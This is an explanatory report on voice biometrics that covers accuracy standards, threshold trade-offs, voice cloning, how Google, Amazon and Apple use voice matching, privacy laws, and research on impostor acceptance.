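FIDO's lower laboratory standard reflects the size of the test. Levels 1 and 2 require 25 people, who form 300 pairs. If no pair matches, and the comparisons are independent, the laboratory can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate of false matches is below about 1 per cent. The "plus" levels require 245 people, or 29,890 pairs, enough to support a limit of about one in 10,000.

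Android's three classes of biometric systems have the same limits on how often a system may accept a stranger or refuse the owner. They differ in how well the system resists deliberate attacks and tampering with the phone's software. A system in the lowest class can unlock the screen but cannot confirm the owner's identity to other apps. For voice, Android asks testers to play recordings of the owner and to have people listen to the owner and try to imitate them. Android's *Biometrics* ranks even the best biometric below a PIN, pattern or password.

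An assistant that had to meet these limits with a one-second phrase would be nearly useless. Under the bell-curve assumptions of the earlier worked example, Apple's 2018 voice check would refuse its owner about 61 per cent of the time if it accepted one stranger in 10,000, and 75 per cent of the time if it accepted one in 50,000. Under the same assumptions, a system would need an equal error rate of about 0.36 per cent to meet both of NIST's figures, or both of Android's. These estimates are rough at such strict settings. Borodin and colleagues reached that error rate with four seconds of speech, but not after they damaged the recordings.

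In 2021 one supplier, ID R&D, reported that its voice software had reached the standard, accepting 0.01 per cent of impostors and refusing 5 per cent of genuine users in outside testing, according to Biometric Update's *Third-party test shows ID R&D leap forward in voice biometrics accuracy*. The company said voice had not previously been secure enough to unlock phones or laptops.

NIST also limits repeated attempts, because each one gives an impostor another chance. A system without protection against fakes may allow five failures in a row before it imposes a delay, and 50 before it disables biometrics. If the attempts are independent and each has a one in 10,000 chance of success, a stranger's chance of getting in is about one in 2,000 after five attempts and one in 200 after 50. At the 3.2 per cent that Apple measured in 2018, five attempts would give a stranger about a 15 per cent chance.

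### Whom a strict check refuses

NIST's limit on accepting strangers applies to every demographic group, but its advice on refusing the right person has no such condition. A system could therefore follow the guidelines while refusing the right person much more often in some groups than in others. It must also use the same threshold for everyone, because NIST considers adjusting it for each group impractical.

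A stricter threshold widens any gap in refusal rates between owners. Suppose that, in the earlier worked example, one owner's accent or ageing voice lowers their scores by half a standard deviation. At the loosest setting, the phone refuses this owner about 3 per cent of the time, compared with 0.9 per cent for an average owner. At the strictest setting, the rates are about 56 per cent and 36.5 per cent. The gap grows from about two refusals in every 100 attempts to about 20.

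Companies buying a voice check may not know how large such gaps are. Microsoft tested its Speaker Recognition service across gender, ethnicity and age, and noticed differences between languages on some speech datasets, but its developer guide gives no error rates by group. Microsoft had not tested the service on anyone under 18 or on people with speech disorders. Besides causing refusals, some accents may make a system more likely to accept the wrong person, so Android asks for voice tests with a range of accents.

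A temporary illness can make a voice check fail, and how much trouble this causes depends on who can help. Microsoft gives the example of a call centre where a caller's sore throat makes the check fail, so a member of staff asks security questions instead. Nobody can do that at home, so an owner with laryngitis may lose access to their calendar on the kitchen speaker for days unless they can confirm their identity another way.

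Voices also change with age, especially in adolescence. NIST allows biometric systems to update a stored profile from later samples, much as Apple's profiles grew with use. But the people who most need these updates supply the fewest new samples. A customer who phones the bank twice a year supplies few, and a person the system keeps refusing supplies none if it adds only the recordings it accepts.

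### How banks use a voice score

Two banks could use the same software and still differ greatly in strictness. AWS required each company to choose an acceptance threshold between 0 and 100, according to its *AuthenticationConfiguration*. The threshold alone would not show how many strangers passed, because that depends on how the software assigns scores. *What is Voice ID?*, from the Irish bank AIB, also describes a confidence score, which the bank's system computes by comparing a live caller with a stored voiceprint, or voice profile.

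A bank can also combine the score with other evidence. Microsoft promoted a call-centre product that estimated the risk of fraud from how people sound, how they behave and what they say, along with information unrelated to the body. AWS's service could compare a caller with a watchlist of known fraudsters as well as with the customer's own profile.

Such evidence can allow a bank to use a loose voice threshold. Suppose a bank considers admitting an impostor 1,000 times as bad as refusing a customer. If one caller in 100 is an impostor, then under the threshold rule the bank should accept a voice only if the real customer is about 10 times as likely as somebody else to produce its score. If the call comes from the customer's registered phone, and only one such caller in 10,000 is an impostor, the bank can accept a voice even if somebody else is up to 10 times as likely as the customer to produce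 its score. This threshold is about as loose as the loosest setting in the earlier worked example.

This works only if the bank can trust the other evidence. A fraudster who can make a call appear to come from the customer's phone removes most of the benefit. In an interview for *AWS & Google Have Left the Voice Biometrics Market, Microsoft Is Retreating* (Mitchell, 2025), Matt Smallman, a call-centre security consultant, called it a missed opportunity that phone companies don't give businesses better proof of which device is calling.

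Some financial institutions seem willing to rely on voice alone. In June 2025 Metro Credit Union in Massachusetts was adopting a system that would let members access their accounts "with just their voice", according to Biometric Update's *Amazon to end support for voice biometrics, recommends Pindrop*. The supplier provided that description, and the credit union may still require more proof for a large transfer. Still, the example suggests that some institutions, like assistants, use voice for speed as well as security.

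### Cloned voices

Voice cloning weakens the case for a strict threshold because a good clone can score about as high as the real customer. A bank that sets the threshold high enough to reject the clone will also often reject the customer, so it needs a separate test of whether the speech comes from a live person.

In 2023 the journalist Joseph Cox used a cloned voice to get past the voice check on his own Lloyds Bank account, as Biometric Update's *Journalist uses AI voice to break into own bank account* reported. He made the clone by uploading five minutes of his speech to a free service from ElevenLabs. Once in, he could see his balances and recent transfers. One successful attempt does not show how often such attacks work, but this one required no specialist or expensive equipment.

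OpenAI advised businesses in April 2024 to phase out voice authentication. In July 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Federal Reserve conference that AI had "fully defeated" the voiceprint and that it was "crazy" for financial institutions to still accept one, according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman Says AI Has 'Defeated' Bank Voice ID Protections*. ABA Banking Journal (2026) described voice cloning and similar attacks as increasing rapidly but not yet universal in the banking industry. Both accounts can be right, because a technique may work well before many criminals use it.

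Software that detects fake voices offers some protection. Veridas, a supplier of voice checks, passed a laboratory test that required its software to block every fake, Biometric Update reported. But the test was at level 1, the most basic, and passing it does not guarantee protection against newer cloning methods. Banks also have to turn the protection on. AWS provided a score for fake speech only if a company had enabled fraud detection, so a company that enabled only the speaker check received no warning. Microsoft's Speaker Recognition did not distinguish live voices from recordings. Microsoft suggested asking callers to read a random phrase, which stops a fraudster with an old recording but not one with a program that can say anything in the customer's voice.

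*Banks tighten ID checks as AI deepfakes get better*, in American Banker, describes banks working on stronger verification to counter deepfakes. However, extra checks on callers cannot stop every imitation fraud. Smallman thinks the greatest danger is a fake voice that persuades a customer to reveal a password or authorise a payment. *Italian bank loses $108M to AI messaging fraud* (McConvey, October 2026) reports that fraudsters used AI impersonation to steal €95 million from Fideuram. The theft shows how large the losses can be, but it isn't evidence that a cloned voice passed a voiceprint check.

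### What Amazon and Microsoft withdrew

AWS closed Voice ID to new customers in May 2025 and set 20 May 2026 as the end of support. Its *Amazon Connect Monthly Newsletter* (2025) gave no reason beyond "careful consideration". It recommended either a service from the security company Pindrop or one-time PINs sent by text message.

Outsiders have offered more specific explanations. Simon Marchand, a fraud consultant, told Biometric Update that Amazon lacked the expertise and invested too little. Google removed its own Speaker ID service from its website in July 2025, and Smallman thought both companies had built cheap, "good enough" products that lacked features large banks need. He added that the growing risk of an embarrassing failure as fake speech improved had made it easier for them to leave. Cloning may therefore have contributed, but neither consultant treats it as the only cause.

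Microsoft's case is more complicated because it had more than one product. Bedhiafi (2025), a volunteer moderator, told a developer on Microsoft's support forum that the company had set 30 September 2025 as the retirement date for Speaker Recognition, the service with the default threshold of 0.5. According to Microsoft's *Limited Access to Speaker Recognition*, only registered customers with approved uses could use the service.

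Microsoft also owned Gatekeeper, a voice check for call centres that it acquired when it bought the speech company Nuance in 2022. According to Mitchell, Nuance then held 80 to 90 per cent of the market. In August 2025 Mitchell reported that Gatekeeper was losing ground but had no end date. Resemble AI, which sells a competing product, later wrote in *The Gen AI First Alternative to Nuance Gatekeeper* that support would end in December 2025 for the online version and in June 2026 for the version that companies run themselves.

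Yet in August 2026 Microsoft announced a new voice check for its call-centre software, in *Use voice biometrics to authenticate for increased security* (2026). Companies can combine it with one-time passwords and security questions, but both are optional. A second Microsoft notice with the same title scheduled general release for 15 September. Some banks have also invested in voice checks, including Bank of Ireland, which made them part of a €34 million upgrade of its phone and customer-record systems, according to Biometric Update's *Bank of Ireland to introduce voice biometrics to authentication for phone interactions*.

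### Shopping, but not large transfers

Amazon made the case for looser checks in 2018. Nikko Strom, a senior scientist on the Alexa team, was asked at a conference whether Alexa could approve financial transactions by voice alone. According to GeekWire, he replied that it depended on "how risk-averse you are". He said he would not allow it for large transfers between banks, because "voiceprints are not safe enough for large, important transactions".

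For shopping, however, a customer could choose to let Alexa accept a recognised voice instead of a PIN, and Amazon would send a message to their phone so that they could cancel a mistaken order. Strom's distinction therefore depends on whether a mistake can be reversed as well as on the amount of money. A customer can cancel an Amazon order before it arrives, whereas a bank may be unable to recover money that a thief has already moved.

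The objection to looser matching is that assistants no longer just play music and order batteries. They can also read out private messages, charge a ride to somebody else's account and operate locks. Sholokhov, Kinnunen and colleagues noted in *Voice Biometrics Security* (2019) that a growing number of services already let people log in or authorise payments by voice. A kitchen speaker connected to the front door serves partly as a lock, but it still has to recognise voices from short commands spoken across a noisy room.

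The objection is strongest where nobody can undo the mistake. An owner who gets a notification can cancel an order, but can't undo a visitor hearing a message or someone entering the house. Strom's own reasoning implies that those cases need more than a loose voice match.

An assistant can accept a loose match for timers and songs and still require an extra check before it does something risky. Amazon's PIN rule for cars works this way, although entering a PIN takes time and effort.

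## Which products have loosened, limited or removed voice matching?

Google let people unlock Android phones by voice from 2015 until it withdrew the feature in 2019. Amazon still matches voices on Alexa, but mostly to personalise what people hear, and it requires a PIN or a one-time code before Alexa unlocks a car. Apple requires voice recognition before people can hear private messages on a HomePod. A company can make any of these decisions without changing the threshold for accepting a voice match.

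### Four ways to rely less on a voice

A kitchen speaker may read the owner's appointments to a visitor because the threshold is low and her voice resembles the owner's, or because nobody in the house has enrolled and the speaker has no profile to compare her with. A higher threshold might stop her in the first case but makes no difference in the second. The table separates setting a low threshold and answering without a voice profile from two other choices that people easily confuse with them.

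| Choice | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A loose threshold | A phone accepts a brother's voice as its owner's | Mostly inference from error rates and companies' warnings |
| Matching used only for personalisation | Alexa uses a voice to choose whose ride-hailing account to charge | Amazon's instructions to developers |
| Matching left optional | A Google speaker gives anyone personal results if nobody has enrolled | Google's help pages |
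| Matching withdrawn for a purpose | A voice no longer unlocks an Android phone | Press reports from 2018 and 2019 |

Loosening is the hardest change to document, because companies rarely publish their matching thresholds. Showing that a company had loosened its matching would require error rates for the same product at two dates. Even a clear account of what a match allows reveals little about how close the match has to be, since an assistant could apply a strict threshold to something as trivial as choosing a playlist.

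### Google's voice unlock, 2015 to 2019

Google launched Trusted Voice, an option in Android's Smart Lock settings that let owners unlock their phones by saying "OK Google". Google warned that this was less secure than a PIN or a swipe pattern, and that someone with a similar voice or a recording of the owner could unlock the phone, according to Biometric Update's *Google adds voice recognition unlock feature to Android app*.

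Google could have kept out more people who sounded like the owner by setting a stricter threshold, but it would also have rejected the real owner more often. A good recording or voice clone might still have passed unless Google had some other way to detect it.

The warning included no error rate. Three years later, Apple described a system that accepted other people 3.2 per cent of the time. If Trusted Voice was equally accurate, a stranger's first attempt was about 320 times as likely to succeed as one guess at a random four-digit PIN.

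In October 2018, Google's new Pixel 3 lacked voice unlocking, though the feature still worked on the two earlier Pixel models, according to Android Authority's *You can unlock the Google Pixel and Pixel 2 with your voice* (2018). Pixel 3 owners could still use their voices to check email, calendars and contacts. Android Authority did not know why Google had left the feature out but suspected security was the motive, since Google was promoting the phone's new security chip and had also dropped an older form of face unlocking. It still found it odd that the more secure phone had lost a feature that Google continued to consider suitable for less secure ones.

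Google announced at the CES trade fair in January 2019 that it would remove voice unlocking from all Android devices. By March, some phones were losing it through an update to the Google app, according to Engadget's *‘OK Google’ will no longer fully unlock your phone*. Previously, asking about the weather could unlock the phone and open a weather app. After the change, a matched voice opened only Google Assistant on the lock screen, where the owner could get "personal results" such as calendar entries, email, reminders and shopping lists. The owner had to unlock the phone another way to do anything else.

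Google kept voice matching but reduced what it could unlock. This limits the harm when the system accepts an impostor, but does not make such errors rarer. Engadget welcomed the change because a similar voice or a recording could no longer unlock the whole phone. However, an impostor who passed Voice Match could still reach email and calendars, which are also private. People who used their phones entirely hands-free lost the most. For everyone else, as Engadget pointed out, unlocking with a fingerprint sensor was little trouble.

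Android's current rules for biometric unlocking still include tests for voice systems, so Google has not ruled out voice in principle.

### What Google's Voice Match does now

Google now promotes Voice Match as a way to tell people apart, start a conversation with "Hey Google", and pick up users' speech better in noisy places. Google does not list security among these uses, although Voice Match protects some private information.

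"Hey Google" requires Voice Match on Android phones, so an owner who doesn't want a voice profile must give up the hands-free command, even if they don't mind who else uses the phone. When someone turns Voice Match off for their whole account, Google deletes their voice recordings from the account and the voice models from their devices. Deletion can take up to 24 hours and requires the devices to be online.

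Households can choose whether to use Voice Match on Google's smart speakers and displays, and up to six people can enrol in one home. The device treats an unmatched voice as a guest's only if at least one voice is enrolled. Google warns that anyone can get personal results if the person who set up the device allowed them and nobody has turned on Voice Match for it.

A man who lives alone might set up a smart display, allow personal results so he can hear his appointments, and skip Voice Match because nobody else lives there. A plumber who comes to mend the sink can then ask what is on the man's calendar and get an answer, because the display doesn't check whose voice it hears. If the man enrols in Voice Match, the display treats the plumber as a guest and tells him nothing private unless his voice passes as the owner's.

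A person who removes their voice from a device stops receiving personal results there, so turning Voice Match off later reopens that gap only if somebody allows personal results again.

Voice matching can also lapse without anyone deciding to end it. Google lets an inactive voice model expire after 12 months, and the features that need it stop working. People who speak several languages have to enroll their voice in each language they want to use. Google may therefore treat someone who has enrolled only in English as a guest when they switch to Spanish.

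### Who pays for Mary's ride

Amazon relies less than Google on voice recognition to restrict access. Amazon's *What Is Alexa Voice ID?* lists eight uses for voice ID, and only one, limiting who can place orders, is plainly a restriction. The other seven include skipping news a person has already heard, choosing music, and sending reminders to the right phone. Some of the seven involve private information, such as messages and calendars, but Amazon presents them as ways to personalise the experience.

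This matters a lot once an assistant can spend money, as with Mary, the guest whose ride is charged to John's account. Alexa passes her request to a skill, an outside company's app for Alexa. Every such request identifies the Amazon account registered to the device. If Alexa recognises the speaker, the request also identifies that person. Either identity can come with an access token, a digital key to a ride-hailing account that someone has already linked.

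Amazon tells developers to use the speaker's own token if there is one and otherwise to fall back on the token for the device's account. If there is neither, the skill can offer a general service, ask the customer to link an account, or end the session politely. Suppose that John has linked his ride-hailing account both to his own profile and to the device's Amazon account, while Jane has linked a different one to her own profile. The rule then produces these results:

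| Who asks for a ride | What Alexa concludes | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| John | John | John |
| Jane | Jane | Jane |
| Jane | No match (a false reject) | John |
| Mary, a guest | No match (correct) | John |
| Mary, a guest | Jane (an impostor accept) | Jane |

Mary gets her ride in both of the last two rows. Alexa's voice check can affect only which of her hosts pays for it. With a stricter threshold, John is more likely to pay for Mary's ride, and he would also pay for more of Jane's rides. To stop Mary, the ride-hailing company has to refuse requests from unrecognised voices or ask for further proof. A real company may well do so, because Amazon is describing how a skill can work, and each developer decides what to require.

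Developers who want more certainty can check the confidence level that Alexa attaches to a recognised speaker. A level below 400, such as the 300 in Amazon's examples, means that Alexa has relied on the voice alone. Level 400 means that the speaker has also given the PIN for their Alexa profile. The levels are steps, not percentages. Amazon's guide gives no error rate for level 300, so a developer would have to test Alexa to learn how often it misidentifies speakers at that level.

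The name of the numeric field "authenticationConfidenceLevel" suggests a security check, but Amazon warns in its developer guide that personalisation is not authentication. In the same guide, Amazon tells developers not to use personalisation to handle sensitive information, and bars it from skills for children.

### A PIN for the car

Amazon requires verification when a skill unlocks or disarms a car remotely, rather than leaving the decision to developers. The skill must reach level 400 or ask for a PIN managed by the carmaker, according to Amazon's *Security Testing for Connected Vehicles*, updated in July 2026. To reach level 400, the owner needs a voice ID and either a profile PIN or a one-time password. Owners who use a one-time password must also register a mobile number. To pass Amazon's tests, a skill must prevent a new user without a voice ID from unlocking the car.

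The carmaker's PIN can replace the voice match. It must have at least four digits, and the carmaker should remind the owner to change it every 60 days. After three wrong attempts in a row, the skill must stop accepting the old PIN and require a new one. Someone guessing a random four-digit PIN would therefore have about a 3 in 10,000 chance of getting it right.

The greater danger is that someone overhears the PIN, since the owner says it aloud. A houseguest who has heard the carmaker's PIN knows everything needed to unlock the car. With a profile PIN, the houseguest also has to sound like the owner, so even a fairly loose voice match adds some protection. Neither PIN protects much against a houseguest who has secretly recorded the owner saying it, unless the system can detect a recording.

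The rule covers only unlocking and disarming. For a car skill's other functions, Amazon lets the developer choose how much proof to require. An owner who never sets up a PIN can still use those functions.

### Ordering and paying by voice

Amazon does not apply the same caution to shopping. By default, an Echo lets anyone order on the owner's account, according to Android Police's *how to use alexa voice shopping*. The owner can limit orders to recognised voices, require a spoken code (four digits, according to Amazon's *Require a Voice Code for Purchases with Alexa*), or turn voice purchasing off, as Amazon's *Turn Alexa Voice Purchasing On or Off* explains.

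Amazon's option to limit purchases to recognised voices does not cover digital purchases such as Kindle books, Audible titles and Prime videos. It also excludes Alexa skills and anything paid for through Amazon Pay, its payment service for other companies' sales. The limit can therefore stop a visitor from ordering batteries but not from buying an audiobook.

Some of these mistakes are easy to reverse. Amazon refunds an accidental digital purchase if the customer asks within seven days. When somebody buys goods or services through another company's skill, that company's returns policy applies. The voice-purchasing settings may not apply if the customer gave their card details directly to the other company.

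Alexa+ is extending this kind of purchase. Amazon's *Alexa+ launches new ways to build experiences* (July 2026) announced a checkout that uses the cards already saved in a customer's Amazon account. The tools for building it are in preview, and companies including Fandango, Priceline and Taskrabbit plan to use them this year. An executive at Atom Tickets, another of these companies, said that customers would choose a film, a showing and seats and then pay, "all via voice".

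The checkout involves a screen at one point, according to Amazon's *Payments for Alexa+*. When a customer asks to buy something, Alexa displays a message telling them to scan a QR code or open a notification in the Alexa app. They then permit the seller to use their Amazon wallet, the purchase resumes, and Alexa presents the account's default card. Alternatively, customers can link an existing account with the seller, typically once and on a phone, and afterwards choose among the cards saved in that account.

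Neither sequence, as Amazon describes it, includes a voice match or a PIN. Permission given on a phone is decent evidence that somebody with access to the owner's account agreed to let the seller use a card, but much weaker evidence of who is talking to the kitchen speaker a month later. If the permission is still in force, and neither Amazon nor the seller adds another check, a visitor could buy cinema tickets with the owner's card. The limit to recognised voices may not prevent this, because it does not cover Amazon Pay, which is used in two of the three standard ways to connect an Amazon wallet.

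Sellers have a reason to prefer few checks, because they may lose a sale to a false reject, while the cardholder is the first to suffer if the check accepts an impostor. Amazon advises sellers to support both kinds of wallet to minimize "friction and customer drop-offs". Amazon designs the voice check but neither starts the charge nor acts as the seller of record, the business formally responsible for the sale, so it has less at stake in each payment than a bank has when it identifies a caller.

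### Apple's rules for HomePods and iPhones

A HomePod owner must turn on voice recognition before turning on Personal Requests, the feature that gives access to messages, calendars, notes and phone calls. This should prevent a plumber from hearing the owner's calendar, as one can on a Google display with no enrolled voices. Apple also requires people to set up voice recognition to control "secure accessories", a category that includes door locks, through a HomePod.

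On HomePod, a recognised voice does more than personalise an answer, and for some requests Apple adds a confirmation step on the owner's iPhone. iMore's *How to turn personal requests off on HomePod* describes the setting that requires this step, called "For Secure Requests". It also notes that owners can turn Personal Requests on when they are alone and off when they have company, which would avoid relying on voice matching around guests.

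According to Apple's *Set up voice recognition and Personal Requests*, owners receive a notification on their phone after a HomePod carries out a Personal Request, unless they have turned these notifications off. This helps an owner discover that a guest has passed as them, but only after the guest has heard any message the HomePod read aloud.

Setting up Personal Requests can also make Siri on the owner's iPhone easier for other people to reach. Apple requires owners to let Siri work while the phone is locked, and to let a button start it as well as the spoken phrase. The voice check that Apple described in 2018 examined the words "Hey Siri", and somebody holding the phone can press the button instead of saying them. What they could then learn depends on what else the phone protects when locked.

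Apple is still building products around voice recognition. Jadhav (2026) reports in *Apple HomePod mini 2 uses voice biometrics to personalize Siri AI* that the HomePod mini 2 can tell up to six users apart and connect each person's requests with their own messages, calendar, reminders and music.

The three companies differ most in how they treat a voice that matches nobody:

| | Google speakers and displays | Alexa | HomePod |
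|---|---|---|---|
| An unrecognised voice | A guest, without personal results | A general user of the device's Amazon account | A guest, limited to music, timers, news and the like |
| A home where nobody has enrolled | Anyone gets personal results if the person who set up the device allowed them | Everyone is a general user of the account | Nobody can turn on Personal Requests |
| Main danger to the owner | Leaving Voice Match off | Linked accounts and saved cards | An impostor accept |

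### Consent laws and deleted recordings

Besides security, privacy law is a reason to leave voice matching off. A voice profile is personal data, and several laws restrict how companies collect it. The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 explicitly covers voiceprints. Before collecting one, a company must explain in writing why it wants the voiceprint and how long it will keep it, and must obtain a written release. Individuals can sue companies that violate the act. Texas also requires notice and consent before a company captures a voiceprint for a commercial purpose, but only the state's attorney general can enforce that law.

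The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation treats biometric data used to identify a particular person as a special category of data, along with health records. To process it, a company needs the person's explicit consent or another of the exceptions the regulation lists.

Such rules favour optional enrolment, because a company that made everyone in a house enrol could hardly call their consent free. The rules fit visitors less well, because a smart speaker has to analyse a visitor's voice to check whether it matches an enrolled user's. The owner can agree to the terms on a phone while enrolling, but the visitor's voice is analysed without consent. How much this matters legally may depend on what the company calculates from the visitor's speech and how long it keeps the result. In its description of Voice Match for Google Assistant, Google promises to delete the comparison data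 as soon as the check is over.

How far these laws have shaped particular products can only be inferred. Google acknowledges that voice models "may be considered biometric data in some areas" but doesn't name the areas. Amazon says something similar about visual ID, which recognises faces, but not in its description of voice ID. The press reports on the end of voice unlocking attributed it to security and did not mention privacy law.

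A customer's privacy settings can end voice matching. Amazon builds a voice ID from recordings of the customer and updates it over time. If a customer chooses not to save any recordings, Amazon deletes every voice ID on the account, according to Amazon's *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy*. Voice ID may also stop working for customers who have their recordings deleted automatically after three or 18 months, because the deleted recordings can include recordings Amazon used for the voice ID. Amazon also deletes a voice ID that Alexa has not recognised for 18 months.

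In 2025, some Echo owners in the United States lost voice ID when Amazon changed their privacy setting, TechRepublic's *Do You Hear What I Hear?* reported. They had been using an option, available on three Echo models, that let Alexa process requests on the device without sending recordings to Amazon. Amazon ended that option on 28 March, saying that new generative AI features needed its cloud computers, according to SecurityWeek's *Amazon Ends Little-Used Privacy Feature That Let Echo Users Opt Out*. It switched the remaining users to "Don't save recordings", under which Amazon receives each recording but deletes it after processing.

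Fewer than 0.03 per cent of customers had used the old option, so the change affected few people. But any Alexa customer who chooses not to save recordings also loses voice ID.

Apple's approach suggests that this trade-off depends partly on design. According to Apple's *Siri, Dictation & Privacy*, the company does not store the audio of Siri requests unless the customer opts in to helping improve Siri. To recognise its owner better, Siri shares a small sample of requests among the owner's devices, using end-to-end encryption so that Apple cannot read them. An owner can stop this sharing by turning off Siri in iCloud, Apple's online storage service, but a HomePod then cannot recognise voices.

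An Alexa household that saves no recordings has no voice IDs, so Alexa can't restrict orders to recognised voices. The family has to use a spoken code or turn voice purchasing off. To unlock a car through Alexa, they need the carmaker's PIN, since both of Amazon's own methods require a voice ID.

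## How often does the wrong voice pass?

How often a voice check accepts the wrong person depends mostly on who that person is. Shirvanian, Vo and Saxena (2019), in *Quantifying the Breakability of Voice Assistants*, found that strangers of the other gender never passed as the owner of a phone app. Strangers of the same gender passed in up to 26 per cent of attempts, and recordings of the owner passed every time. Relatives probably fall between same-gender strangers and recordings, but the main tests of relatives used laboratory models, not commercial assistants. Apple's 2018 system accepted 3.2 per cent of other people's attempts, but any single figure like this is an average over the voices the company tested.

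### Strangers

Shirvanian and colleagues tested two voice assistants, a phone-unlocking feature and two sign-in apps, all real products. They gave the apps code names because two makers had asked not to be identified. Five women and five men took turns as the owner. To represent strangers, the researchers played each app recordings of the other nine participants and one member of the research team.

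| App | Owner refused | Other-gender strangers accepted | Same-gender strangers accepted | Recordings of the owner accepted | Synthetic copies accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-in app "Rose" | 3% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 97% |
| Sign-in app "Tan" | 0% | 0% | 7% | 100% | 96% |
| Android assistant "Jet" | 0% | 0% | 18% | 100% | 97% |
| Android phone unlocking "Rust" | 0% | 0% | 22% | 100% | 96% |
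| iPhone assistant "Mint" | 0% | 0% | 26% | 100% | 98% |

The assistants and the phone lock accepted many more same-gender strangers than the sign-in apps did, which is consistent with their makers having chosen looser thresholds. Rose accepted no strangers and was the only app that ever refused its owner.

These percentages come from few attempts. Same-gender strangers made about 45 attempts on each app, so the 26 per cent for Mint represents about 12 acceptances. Even if the attempts were independent, that count would be compatible with a true rate from about 16 to 41 per cent. Rose accepted none of the strangers' attempts, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7 per cent.

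The test was still large enough to cast doubt on the advertising for Tan. Its maker said the software rejected 99.999 per cent of impostors, but Tan accepted about three of roughly 45 same-gender impostor attempts.

The measured error rate also depends on the mix of voices in the test. Mint accepted about 12 per cent of the attempts by all 100 strangers, less than half its rate for strangers of the owner's gender. A company could therefore report a lower error rate for the same product by including more voices of the other gender in its test.

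### Twenty voices on Alexa

In *Evaluating Synthetic Command Attacks on Smart Voice Assistants*, He, Kundu and Ahamad (2024) tested Amazon's live Alexa service because other assistants do not disclose a confidence level to outside developers. They wrote an Alexa skill to record the level and observed four values: 0, 100, 200 and 300, which is the highest level possible from voice alone.

The researchers set up 20 voice profiles, based on ten men and ten women aged 18 to 26 whose accents included Scottish, Indian, Irish and American. They enrolled each profile with synthetic speech modelled on the real person's voice, to avoid handling people's biometric data. They then tested commands that ranged from "Alexa, what is my name?" to a request to unlock a car.

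They produced these commands either with the same natural-sounding speech program as the enrolment or by joining fragments of the person's real recordings into new sentences, which sounded cruder. They tested each profile with the matching voice and the nine others of the same gender, which made 180 mismatched pairs.

| Result | Natural-sounding speech | Cruder speech |
|---|---|---|
| Matching voices at level 300 | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
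| Mismatched pairs at level 100 or lower | 136 of 180 | 127 of 180 |
| Mismatched pairs at level 200 or higher | 44 of 180 (24%) | 53 of 180 (29%) |

A skill that accepted level 200 would have let in the wrong voice for about a quarter of these pairs. The totals combine levels 200 and 300, so a skill that required 300 would have let in at most that share, possibly much less.

Speech quality made little difference. Alexa gave the natural and the cruder speech the same level for 112 of the 180 mismatched pairs. The levels differed by one step for another 60 pairs and by two steps for only eight. The researchers' choice of which voices to pair seems to have mattered more than how they produced the speech.

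These figures don't measure how often Alexa accepts an impostor in a home. Both speakers in every pair were the same gender, which leaves out the strangers who are easiest to reject. The researchers passed the audio between programs on a computer, so it never went through a loudspeaker, a room or an Echo's microphones.

The synthetic enrolment could have distorted the results in either direction. A speech program's voice varies less than a person's, which can change with a cold or while eating, so it matches its own profile more easily. But 20 voices from the same program may also have more in common than the voices of 20 people, which would make the wrong voices harder to reject.

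The paper is slightly inconsistent about the matching voices. In its summary of findings, 90 per cent of users reached the highest level, but in the detailed results for the cruder speech, 19 of 20 did, or 95 per cent. The remaining profile, a woman's, reached 200. The difference between the two percentages is too small to affect the main result.

Some voices matched other people's profiles unusually well. A 22-year-old woman from Dublin and a 19-year-old man from New Jersey had the highest average confidence levels against profiles that were not their own. Amazon customers cannot tell whether someone they know has such a voice.

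### The closest voice in a crowd

An average error rate hides this kind of variation. Suppose that 100 strangers each try a phone many times and that 3.2 per cent of all their attempts succeed. Every stranger might get in about three times in 100, or 96 of them might never get in while the other four succeed 80 per cent of the time. The average is the same, but in the second case the phone offers very little protection to an owner who shares an office with one of those four.

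Sholokhov and colleagues measured how far the two figures can differ. They defined a worst-case rate as the chance that a system accepts the voice most similar to the owner's among N randomly chosen people. When N is 1, this is the ordinary impostor-accept rate. As N grows, the group is more likely to include somebody who sounds very much like the owner, so the rate rises even if the software and threshold stay the same.

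One study tested two laboratory models that were widely used at the time, using 18 recordings of each of 2,000 celebrities, which gave 324 comparisons for every pair of people. The researchers repeatedly picked an enrolled speaker, found the closest voice in a random group of the same gender, and counted how often that voice passed.

The strictest threshold was set by counting a false acceptance as ten times as bad as a false rejection. Under the bell-curve assumption of the earlier worked example, the models' equal error rates imply that this threshold lets through about 1 per cent of ordinary same-gender strangers. But the closest of 1,000 voices passed 12 to 28 per cent of the time, depending on the model and the gender.

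The researchers extrapolated to larger crowds by fitting a statistical model to the scores and simulating up to 100,000 impostors. At their loosest threshold, for which they counted a false rejection as ten times as bad as a false acceptance, the model predicted that the closest impostor's voice would pass 95 to 98 per cent of the time.

The model's predictions were close to the measured rates at the loosest threshold but too high at the strictest, partly because the model overstated how much the closest voices' scores varied. For men's voices on one system, the model's first worst-case estimate at the strictest threshold was 70 per cent with 100,000 candidates. The estimate fell to 54 per cent after the researchers adjusted the model by hand to fit the measurements.

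A deliberate search for a matching voice would be harder than these figures suggest. They apply to an impostor who can use both the owner's enrolment recordings and the system under attack. When the researchers took away either advantage in a further test, the closest voice they found passed less often. Sholokhov and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which volunteers used a similar search to look for targets among more than 7,000 celebrities. None of the volunteers came close to being accepted.

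Most phone owners will never have 1,000 people try to use their phone, so the average false acceptance rate is a fair guide to the risk from a single chance encounter. But a company that sells millions of phones will have some customers whose closest colleague or flatmate regularly passes verification. The average greatly understates the risk for those customers, and their phones don't warn them about it.

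### A voice that matches many people

In *Dictionary Attacks on Speaker Verification*, Marras, Korus and colleagues (2022) tried to create a recording that would match as many people as possible, rather than find the voice closest to one person. An attacker with such a recording needs no sample of the victim's voice. The term "dictionary attack" comes from password guessing, where it means trying the most common passwords first.

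Like the closest-voice result, the idea depends on some people's voices being easier to confuse than others'. Biometrics researchers call people who easily match others "wolves" and people whom others easily match "lambs". The woman from Dublin in the Alexa test was a wolf to some extent.

Marras and colleagues used a computer to alter ordinary recordings until they resembled a group of 1,000 speakers, then tested the altered recordings on 1,000 different people. They set the threshold to accept 1 per cent of attempts by the wrong speaker. On average, the altered recordings matched 69 per cent of the women and 38 per cent of the men, up from 2.4 per cent and 0.4 per cent before alteration. The researchers attributed women's greater vulnerability to an accidental bias in the voice models.

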